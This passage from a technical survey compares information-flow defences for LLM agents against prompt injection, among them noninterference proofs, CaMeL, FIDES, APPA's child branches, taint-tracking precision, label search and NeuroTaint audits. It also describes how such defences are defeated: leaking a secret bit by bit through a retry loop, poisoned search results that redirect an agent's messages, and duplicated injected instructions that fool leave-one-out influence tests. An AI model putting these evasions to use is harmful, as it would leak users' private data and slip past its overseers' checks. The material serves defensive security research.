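Garby and colleagues prove a form of noninterference for every program in the calculus, including programs that run code written by a model. Take two runs that differ only in data an observer may not see. For each outcome the observer could see, take the larger of its probabilities in the two runs. The theorem requires these larger figures to add up to at most 100%. Suppose A can see whether the assistant sends "open" or "closed", and the salary letter, which A may not read, either mentions a pay cut or does not:

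| Letter | Sends "open" | Sends "closed" | Never finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| mentions a pay cut | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| does not | 80% | 5% | 15% |

The larger figures are 90% and 5%, which add up to 95%, so the theorem allows this program. It rules out a program that sends "open" 90% of the time in one case and "closed" 90% of the time in the other, since the total would be 180%. If both runs always finish, the probabilities must match exactly.

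A label check may stop a run before it finishes, and the secret may affect how often that happens. Garby and colleagues prove that what the observer sees can differ between the two runs by at most the average chance of not finishing, which is 12.5% here. One run therefore leaks little, but repeated runs can leak a lot. Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL sits inside an ordinary loop that retries blocked attempts and does not track labels. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on one bit of a secret, so an attacker could use the loop to extract the whole secret bit by bit. They also found Fenton's leak in CaMeL, which raises a variable's label only on the branch that runs.

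A second theorem shows that the confidentiality guarantee still holds when a program endorses untrusted data, so a mistaken endorsement cannot by itself release a secret. Garby and colleagues wrote their proofs in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and their verification includes the interpreter that calls the model. The theorems take the labels on incoming data as given, so they offer no protection if somebody marks a stranger's email as trusted. They also do not remove label creep, since a conversation that has taken in untrusted text stays untrusted until the program clears it.

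Garby and colleagues tested an agent written in the calculus on AgentDojo's banking tasks. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with policy checks off, and turning those checks on halved CaMeL's score. The attack succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs. Banking is a reasonable choice because many of its tasks are data-dependent, but it is only one of AgentDojo's four areas.

### Branches that return a closed value

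A quarantined model can answer questions about text it receives, but it cannot follow a link or open a second file. *APPA* describes an agent that does this reading in a child branch, a copy of its conversation that continues separately and can call tools. The process has four steps:

1. The parent conversation fixes the form of the answer before the branch starts.
2. The child receives a copy of the conversation and the parent's label.
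3. The child reads what it needs, and only its own label rises.
4. The child returns a value in the fixed form, and the system discards the rest of the branch.

The child has to inherit the parent's label because it also inherits the parent's text. If it started at the bottom of the lattice, private data from the parent's conversation would lose its restriction when copied into the child. The child's answer may be a yes or no, a number within set limits, a choice from a closed list, or a short record made of these, but never free text.

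In an example from *APPA*, a support agent must read a public issue tracker and then update an internal database. The child reads the page and returns a ticket number, a severity and a component name. With 10,000 possible ticket numbers, four severities and ten components, the answer has 400,000 possible values, which is less than 19 bits. That is too little to carry a useful injected instruction, so the parent can still write to the database.

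The answer can still be false. If the page contains hidden instructions, the child may report a critical fault as "trivial", which is a permitted value. Checking an answer's form does not show whether it is true, so the value stays untrusted by default. The parent's label rises when it accepts the value, as with any other untrusted data.

The parent keeps its old label only if whoever deployed the agent has decided in advance to treat answers of this form as trusted. This decision is an endorsement limited to a small set of values. A yes or no about the salary letter needs a similar decision before the parent can use it in a message to A, because limiting the answer to yes or no does not make it public.

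Discarding a branch does not undo what the child did. An email the child sent remains sent. The system also keeps one log for all branches, so if a rule allows a document to be released only once, a release by a child counts toward that limit.

Before running a call, APPA computes the label that the context would have afterwards. If the label would rise, the agent has to accept the rise explicitly or do the read in a child branch. This also catches tools that read and send in one call, such as a tool that fetches a confidential ledger and emails it to an outside lawyer. A check that used only the context's current label would let the email go, because the context contains nothing secret before the call.

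To test the design, APPA's developers wrote Bench-Corp, a set of 20 simulated office tasks. In one, the agent confirms that an employee's personnel record is on file, logs the check, and then sends a routine notice to the whole company. They ran three versions with one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, under an ordinary prompt and under one that encouraged shortcuts and obedience to embedded instructions:

| Version | Tasks completed, ordinary prompt | Tasks completed, risky prompt |
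|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 87% | 89% |
| Without child branches | 57% | 56% |
| Without repair plans | 35% | 35% |

No attack succeeded in any version. Without branches, completion averaged 56.5%, about 31 percentage points lower than with them. Removing repair plans, which let the agent carry out a listed way of clearing a refusal, lowered completion even more. The two losses overlap, so their sum is not the total benefit of recovery.

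This is good evidence that branches help on tasks where a public action follows a private read. However, Bench-Corp consists largely of such tasks because its developers designed it to exercise APPA's mechanisms. Each percentage comes from five repetitions of the same 20 tasks, and the figures for the complete system come from an earlier run. The paper's corresponding author lists an address at Archestra, a software vendor, and no outside group ran the test.

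APPA's developers left AgentDojo out of their evaluation for two reasons, which also affect how to read the FIDES and SPA results. They found that GPT-5.6 Luna, with no defence, obeyed none of the injected instructions in 160 of AgentDojo's office runs, whereas GPT-4o had obeyed 31%. A defence tested on the newer model would therefore appear to block every attack even if it did nothing. Most AgentDojo tasks also end soon after the agent has read something and acted on it, so there is little later work that a clean context could help.

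The same paper has newer results for FIDES, whose mechanisms Microsoft now includes in its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. APPA's developers set up one version that only tracked labels and checked calls, and another that also hid data in variables and used a quarantined model. They ran both on AgentThreatBench, an existing set of 24 tasks on agent security. Under the ordinary prompt, the agents completed these shares:

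| Model | FIDES, labels and checks only | FIDES, with hiding and quarantine | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.8% | 26.7% | 69.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72.5% | 65.8% | 64.2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70.8% | 40.0% | 75.8% |

Hiding data lowered the share of completed tasks with all three models, the opposite of what Costa and colleagues found in 2025. On Bench-Corp, the two FIDES versions did about equally well, at 36% to 46%. Both depended on policies that APPA's developers wrote, and the version without hiding didn't check the path from the agent's memory to the user, so it had fewer calls to block. The results therefore reflect these two configurations, and a team at Microsoft might have set up either one differently.

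## Labelling by actual influence

Hiding restricted text from the planning model helps only until the model reads it. Once the salary letter is in the context, the join rule labels every later message H, including one about office hours. A tracker could give that message a lower label if it could show that the message does not depend on the letter.

Trackers trade off soundness against precision. A sound tracker never under-taints, so every label is at least as restrictive as the data's real dependence on its sources requires. A precise tracker rarely over-taints. Labelling data with the join of everything in the context is sound but imprecise, while labelling everything L never over-taints but protects nothing. B finds out about over-tainting when a harmless notice fails, but a leak caused by under-tainting may go unseen.

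### Over-tainting in ordinary programs

*An Empirical Study of Information Flows in Real-World JavaScript*, by Staicu, Schoepe and colleagues, measured what precision and soundness cost in 56 programs, each with at least one known security problem. Their tool tracked labels while the programs ran, at several levels of strictness. The levels differ in how they treat this program, where the letter is H and the greeting starts as L:

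```
greeting := "Hello"
if letter mentions a pay cut then greeting := "Bad luck"
note := greeting + ", the office opens at nine"
save(note, B's private notes)
```

Saving the note is harmless, because B may read the letter. If the letter does mention a pay cut, four kinds of monitor behave as follows:

| Monitor | What it does at line 2 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Taint tracking (explicit flows only) | leaves the greeting at L | saves the note as L |
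| Observable tracking (adds branches that run) | raises the greeting to H | saves the note as H |
| No-sensitive-upgrade | stops the program | saves nothing |
| Permissive-upgrade | marks the greeting "partially leaked" | stops at line 3, when the program uses the greeting |

The last two rules exist for the case where the letter mentions no pay cut. Line 2 then does nothing, and the greeting stays L under all four monitors. If the program then mailed the note to A instead of saving it, A could infer from "Hello" that B's pay is safe. Staicu and colleagues call this a hidden implicit flow, because the information comes from a branch that did not run. No-sensitive-upgrade is the rule that stopped Fenton's program inside its secret branch. The permissive-upgrade rule stops a program only if it uses the variable afterwards, so it stops fewer harmless runs. In the study, no-sensitive-upgrade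 raised on average 5.46 times as many alarms.

A programmer can avoid the stop by adding an upgrade statement before line 3, which raises the greeting to H whichever way the branch went. The program then always saves the note but can never mail it to A. Staicu and colleagues inserted these statements automatically by running each program's tests repeatedly and adding one wherever the monitor stopped the program.

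Staicu and colleagues measured creep with the label creep ratio, the share of assignments so far in a run that stored an H value. The ratio can fall when the program assigns public data, but it rose steadily in most of the programs. Its maximum averaged 20%, which they call relatively low and attribute to their policies, each of which targeted one known problem. A policy that labeled more sources would probably produce a higher ratio.

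The ratio was 45.4% lower under taint tracking than under observable tracking, and adding hidden flows changed it by only another 0.3%. Nearly all the extra creep from stricter tracking came from branches that ran.

The ratio counts every H label, including the justified ones, so an average maximum of 20% does not mean that 20% of the data was over-tainted. The alarms are better evidence of over-tainting. Taint tracking alone detected all the integrity problems and all the problems in the server-side modules. In five programs the stricter monitors reported additional flows, and Staicu and colleagues judged all of them false alarms. Only the browser scripts that identify visitors or probe their browsing history needed observable tracking, and no program needed tracking of hidden flows.

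Staicu and colleagues attribute the difference to who wrote the code. Server modules leak through programmers' mistakes, which mostly copy data directly. The author of a script that identifies visitors leaks information on purpose, and uses branches because browsers already block the direct routes. An LLM agent's developer is trustworthy, but a model that has obeyed an injected instruction carries out the attacker's aims, so the reassuring result for server modules may not carry over to agents.

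Tools that track labels through machine instructions face the same choice in table lookups. Suppose a program capitalises a secret word by using each letter as a position in a public table of capitals. The table's entries are public, so a tracker that ignores the position loses the secret's label. A tracker that follows positions and addresses keeps the label, but risks the taint explosion that a wrongly marked stack pointer can cause. Researchers were already disputing in 2009 whether trackers should follow addresses.

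### Finding the documents a reply needed

*Crossing the NL/PL Divide* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a call to a language model as a boundary that no existing program analysis can cross.

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, don't try to follow data through the model. They test whether the model could have produced nearly the same reply from fewer documents, in four steps:

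1. The model answers the prompt with all the documents in its context, giving a first reply y.
2. The system considers labels lower than the join. For each candidate label L′, it keeps only the documents labeled L′ or below, and measures how well the model can still account for y from those.
3. It chooses a label for which the fit is almost as good, and has the model answer again from the remaining documents alone.
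4. It discards y and returns the second reply, y′, with the label L′.

Perplexity measures the fit, and is roughly the inverse of the probability that the model gives to each word of the reply y. If the model gives each word a probability of 0.8 when it has every document, the perplexity is 1/0.8 = 1.25. If removing an untrusted web page lowers the probability to 0.75, the perplexity rises to 1.33, a difference of 0.08. This is within the tolerance λ of 0.2 that Siddiqui and colleagues used in one of their tests, so the page counts as unnecessary. If the probability fell to 0.5 instead, the perplexity would be 2, and the page and its label would have to stay.

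Step 4 makes the method much safer than a plain estimate because the output comes from a run in which the model never received the higher-labelled documents. A wrong estimate therefore makes the answer worse, whereas a system that kept y and only lowered its label would leak. Suppose a trusted article reports that a phone now comes in red, and an untrusted one lists five other new colours. If the search wrongly drops the untrusted article, the answer is incomplete but contains nothing from that article.

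Siddiqui and colleagues tested the search with the 7- and 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 models. The first test used invented personal records spread over 14 documents, each with its own label, so each reply had 2¹⁴ (16,384) possible labels. The second used pairs of news articles, one trusted and one not. The third used 40 handwritten conversations between a user and an agent, 20 of which allowed a lower label than the join.

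| Test | What the search got right | 7B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal records | found exactly the right sets of documents | 85.9% | 85.9% |
| News articles | lowered the label where possible | 56.7% | 39.3% |
| Agent conversations | lowered the label where possible | 85.0% | 95.0% |
| Agent conversations, asking the model which documents it used | lowered the label where possible | 45.0% | 80.0% |

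In the agent test, the second replies were slightly closer to the reference answers than the first ones, so the lower labels did not make the answers worse. But the 85% figure is based on only 20 conversations (17 of 20), and its 95% confidence interval is about 62% to 97%. In the news test, about 23% of the lower labels that the smaller model chose left out a document the answer needed. The result also depends heavily on the tolerance λ. Accuracy fell when λ was much too high or too low, and the best value for the news articles was well above the best value for the records.

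The news test gives a rough idea of how much of the rise in labels is over-tainting. About 19% of its questions (647 of 3,465) allowed a lower label than the join, and the join was already the right label for the rest. Siddiqui and colleagues built the test set from matched pairs of articles with questions written by GPT-4, so the share could be very different in an office agent's work. It is probably higher for an assistant that reads thirty messages and then sends a note about office hours.

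The search adds at least two model calls to each reply, and many more if there are many labels, though it stops early when a lower label fits badly. The letter stays in the context, so the next message needs its own search.

### What the choice of label gives away

The second reply comes only from the chosen documents, but the system chose them by comparing y with the full context, so the choice depended on every document. The chosen label can therefore carry information about documents that the reply does not contain.

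Suppose B asks the assistant to tell A what is changing in the office, with the public staff notice and the salary letter both in the context. If the letter contains nothing important, the first reply follows the notice, the search finds that the notice is enough to produce that reply, and A gets a message labeled L. If the letter contains news of a pay cut, the first reply mentions it, no lower label fits, and the check blocks the message. When no message arrives, A learns that the letter contained something important. The choice of label reveals at most one bit per reply when there are two labels, but it could reveal up to 14 bits with 16,384 labels, as in the test on personal records.

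LIO avoids this leak in its isolated blocks by making the programmer fix the result's label in advance.

The choice can also let an attacker influence a reply that carries a trusted label. Suppose the context holds the staffing memo and the budget, both trusted but with different readers, and an untrusted web page that contains an instruction to ignore the budget. If the model follows it, the first reply uses only the memo, so the search finds that the memo is enough. The second reply is generated from the memo alone and labelled T, even though the web page caused the budget to be left out.

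Siddiqui and colleagues claim that the returned text depends only on documents at or below its label, which is true once the label is fixed. They also mention a variant without the leak. If the system knows the output's required label in advance, it can skip the search and give the model only documents at or below that label. The model would then always write the message to A from the staff notice, so A would get a message whatever the letter says. The search is useful when nobody knows yet where the text will go, for example when B saves a summary that they may forward later.

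### What explicit secrecy leaves open

Text can satisfy a guarantee about copied data and still reveal a secret through a choice. Explicit secrecy, the guarantee of FIDES, has this gap by definition. Staicu and colleagues describe the test. Take one run of a program, write down the commands it executed in order, and leave out the branches. If the straight-line program that remains does not leak, the run satisfies explicit secrecy. Suppose the greeting program ends by mailing the note to A, and the letter mentions a pay cut. The straight-line version is:

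```
greeting := "Hello"
greeting := "Bad luck"
note := greeting + ", the office opens at nine"
send(note, A)
```

It contains only constants, so the run passes, although A has learned about the pay cut.

In an agent, the model's decisions are the branches, and the list of tool calls with their arguments is the straight-line program. FIDES is stricter than this test in one respect, because it gives every call the context label, even a call with constant arguments. But information can still influence a call without affecting its label if it reaches the planning model without raising the context label. For example, the model could see how many messages were hidden, and that number decided which chat channel Alice joined.

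Costa and colleagues characterise the properties that run-time tracking can enforce as explicit secrecy combined with safety. A safety property is one that a monitor can enforce by stopping a run before a forbidden step, such as a payment from an untrusted context. Noninterference concerns pairs of runs, but a monitor observes only one. The stricter JavaScript monitors enforce it by also stopping some runs that would have been harmless, as happened to the greeting program.

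*The LLMbda Calculus* adds that the FIDES proof assumes a deterministic model, which always gives the same reply to the same conversation. Real replies vary, so a secret could change how often the assistant chooses one of two permitted messages without changing which messages are possible, and the proof does not cover that case.

A system can track decisions if they happen outside the model. Because SPA's plans contain their branches, Girrens and Wang can use a program counter label, pc, and compute the label of each step as

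label of the step = pc ⊔ label of input 1 ⊔ label of input 2 ⊔ …

If a plan sends A a greeting only when the letter mentions a pay cut, the program counter label is H inside that branch, so SPA rejects the plan. In FIDES, the branching happens inside the model, where a program counter label cannot track it.

### Judges, attention and text matching

RTBAS, a 2025 defence, also screens for what an action really depends on. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) groups it with FIDES as a defence that enforces policies while an agent runs. One of RTBAS's two screeners asks a judge model, and the other reads attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier word contributes to a language model's next word. Attention therefore looks like a direct record of influence.

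Siddiqui and colleagues give two reasons to distrust simple attention scores. Models put heavy weight on certain words regardless of their meaning (an effect called attention sinks), and they handle material in the middle of a long context differently from material at either end. Judge models also have a weakness, as the agent test above illustrates. When Siddiqui and colleagues asked the model itself which documents it had used, the larger model found 80% of the possible improvements and the smaller one 45%. An exactly right answer is harder, because a judge that names two documents out of 14 must also be right to exclude the other twelve. On the personal records, the larger model's answer was exactly right 13% of the time and the smaller one's 2%.

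Cai and colleagues built NeuroTaint, which examines an agent's log after a run and reports which untrusted sources influenced which sensitive actions. It doesn't lower labels or block anything. It is still useful evidence on over-tainting, because it looks for actual influence where the join assumes it. For each sensitive call, NeuroTaint applies these tests to every source that could have reached it, and stops at the first that succeeds:

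1. It checks for a unique marker that it earlier attached to the source's text.
2. It measures how many characters the call's arguments share, in order, with the source, and reports a flow above 15%.
3. It compares the meaning of the two texts by turning each into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measuring how closely the lists point in the same direction.
4. It repeats that comparison with the source cut into short pieces, so that one planted paragraph does not disappear in a long page.
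5. If no text matches, it gives a judge model two versions of the history, one with the source replaced by neutral text, and asks whether the agent would still have made the call.

The fifth test looks for implicit flows. In one of Cai and colleagues' scenarios, a poisoned search result states that all results must go to an outside address before any other step. The agent sends its ordinary research notes there. The notes contain nothing from the poisoned page, but the agent would not have sent them if it had not read that page.

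NeuroTaint also saves the record of sources with anything the agent stores, so a note still has its origin attached when another session reads it days later. Cai and colleagues report that the audit adds about 0.25 seconds to each run.

### Counting the false alarms

Cai and colleagues wrote 400 scenarios for 20 agent frameworks. In half, untrusted content influences a sensitive action. In the other half it does not, although the source and the action often both occur. Against a baseline that they call FIDES, NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 real flows to the baseline's 108, and raised 16 false alarms to the baseline's 106. The false alarms split unevenly:

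| Harmless scenarios | Number | False alarms, NeuroTaint | False alarms, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source and the action both occur, without influence | 140 | 1 | 94 |
| Clean runs | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| The source and the action concern the same topic | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| The model could have known the content from training | 6 | 1 | 3 |

NeuroTaint's advantage comes almost entirely from the first row. It was wrong every time in the third row, because text about the same subject looks like text that came from the source. For example, a message that gives only the date from the project plan would resemble several of the six documents about the office move.

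Which row matters more depends on the agent's work. Based on the first and third rows, NeuroTaint raises fewer false alarms than the baseline as long as less than about 65% of the harmless cases involve overlapping topics. The share would be far below 65% for an assistant that does unrelated errands, but could be above it for one that researches a single subject. This threshold is rough because the third row has only 14 scenarios.

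The count of one false alarm in 140 also needs caution. NeuroTaint normally reports a match in meaning at a similarity of 0.60, but Cai and colleagues used a threshold of 0.95 for what they call safe-control policies. If those policies belong to the harmless scenarios, as the name suggests, the higher threshold suppressed some false alarms. Someone auditing a real agent could not set the threshold this way, because they would not know beforehand which runs were harmless.

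The baseline is a weak test of FIDES. It raised no alarms in four of the 20 frameworks, on either the real flows or the harmless runs, which suggests that it was not observing those frameworks' tools properly. It also missed 23 of the 40 flows in which untrusted text changed what the agent did. The labeled loop that Costa and colleagues describe should catch these, because every call after the poisoned search result carries U. A faithful version of that loop would probably have caught nearly all the real flows and raised alarms on nearly all of the 140 harmless runs in the first row. The table therefore compares NeuroTaint with a rough path check, and shows how often a source and an action can occur together without influence in scenarios built for the purpose.

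Cai and colleagues also sent NeuroTaint's 203 alarms to a second model, which decided whether to block each action as unsafe. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the reviewer, this step removed all 16 false alarms and still caught 179 of the 200 real flows. The reviewer's instructions were to treat marker text in an action as unsafe and to answer "safe" for "topical-overlap" cases, the benchmark's name for the group that NeuroTaint always got wrong. A reviewer without that hint might do worse.

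### Three ways to measure influence

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes graded labels and interventions on a model's inputs as research directions, and early versions of both now exist. They fail in different ways when someone writes text to defeat them.

A graded label replaces the tag "payroll" with an amount, such as "0.1 bits of payroll", so a sink could accept small amounts and refuse large ones. *GIF* (2026) attempts this for language models. It makes small changes to the numbers that represent a stretch of input text and measures how much the probabilities of the model's possible outputs shift. If they barely shift, little information flows from that stretch to the output. A large shift can call for a policy check or a declassification.

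An average measure of influence can miss a rare but serious leak. Suppose an assistant reveals a random four-digit PIN in one reply out of 100 and otherwise says nothing about it. The PIN holds about 13.3 bits, so the average flow is about 0.13 bits per reply. A sink that limits the average flow to one bit would accept every reply, including the one that contains the whole PIN.

Testing small changes to a text also shows only how similar versions would affect the output. For example, an email might tell the assistant to forward the mailbox if anyone mentions a merger. Until someone does, slightly altering the email barely changes the assistant's replies, so its measured influence is close to zero. The same problem arises in a program when a branch does not run. The measurement has to be repeated at every reply, because the email's influence can rise sharply once someone mentions a merger.

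Siddiqui and colleagues test influence by rerunning the model on fewer documents, while NeuroTaint asks a judge to imagine the run without one source. Removing sources one at a time is known to fail when two of them contain the same information. If an attacker puts the same instruction into two emails, the agent still follows it when either email is removed. Each email then appears to have no influence, and a tracker that dropped both labels would treat the attacker's instruction as trusted. NeuroTaint's last step tests sources one at a time, so two matching emails could defeat it whenever no text from them appears in the call. Testing every group of sources would fix this, but 20 sources have more than a million possible groups.

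The method of Siddiqui and colleagues avoids this trap because it removes every document above the candidate label at once. Both emails are untrusted, so it removes both.

The remaining proposal is to track labels through a simpler algorithm extracted from the model. This works only if the algorithm matches the model even on inputs chosen by an attacker. An extracted algorithm could agree with the model on a million ordinary emails and still differ on one that an attacker designed to make them disagree. Researchers would also have to decide which stretches of text get a label, because the model processes words and fragments of words, and nothing in them marks where one source's influence ends.

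Text matching is easier to evade. Shim and colleagues reject embedding similarity for their content checker because it fails on short or restructured outputs. For example, if someone asks whether B's pay is going down, the answer "yes" barely resembles the salary letter but reveals its most sensitive fact.

All of these estimates are dangerous when a system uses them to relabel existing text, because an attacker who gets a page's influence underestimated then gets the page's instructions through with a trusted label. If the system instead discards the first reply and answers again without the page, an underestimate only removes the page from the answer, which doesn't help the attacker. An attacker can still cause label creep by getting the influence overestimated. Siddiqui and colleagues note that someone could add unreliable, distracting text that keeps the system from finding a lower label,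 which would leave the assistant with the join.
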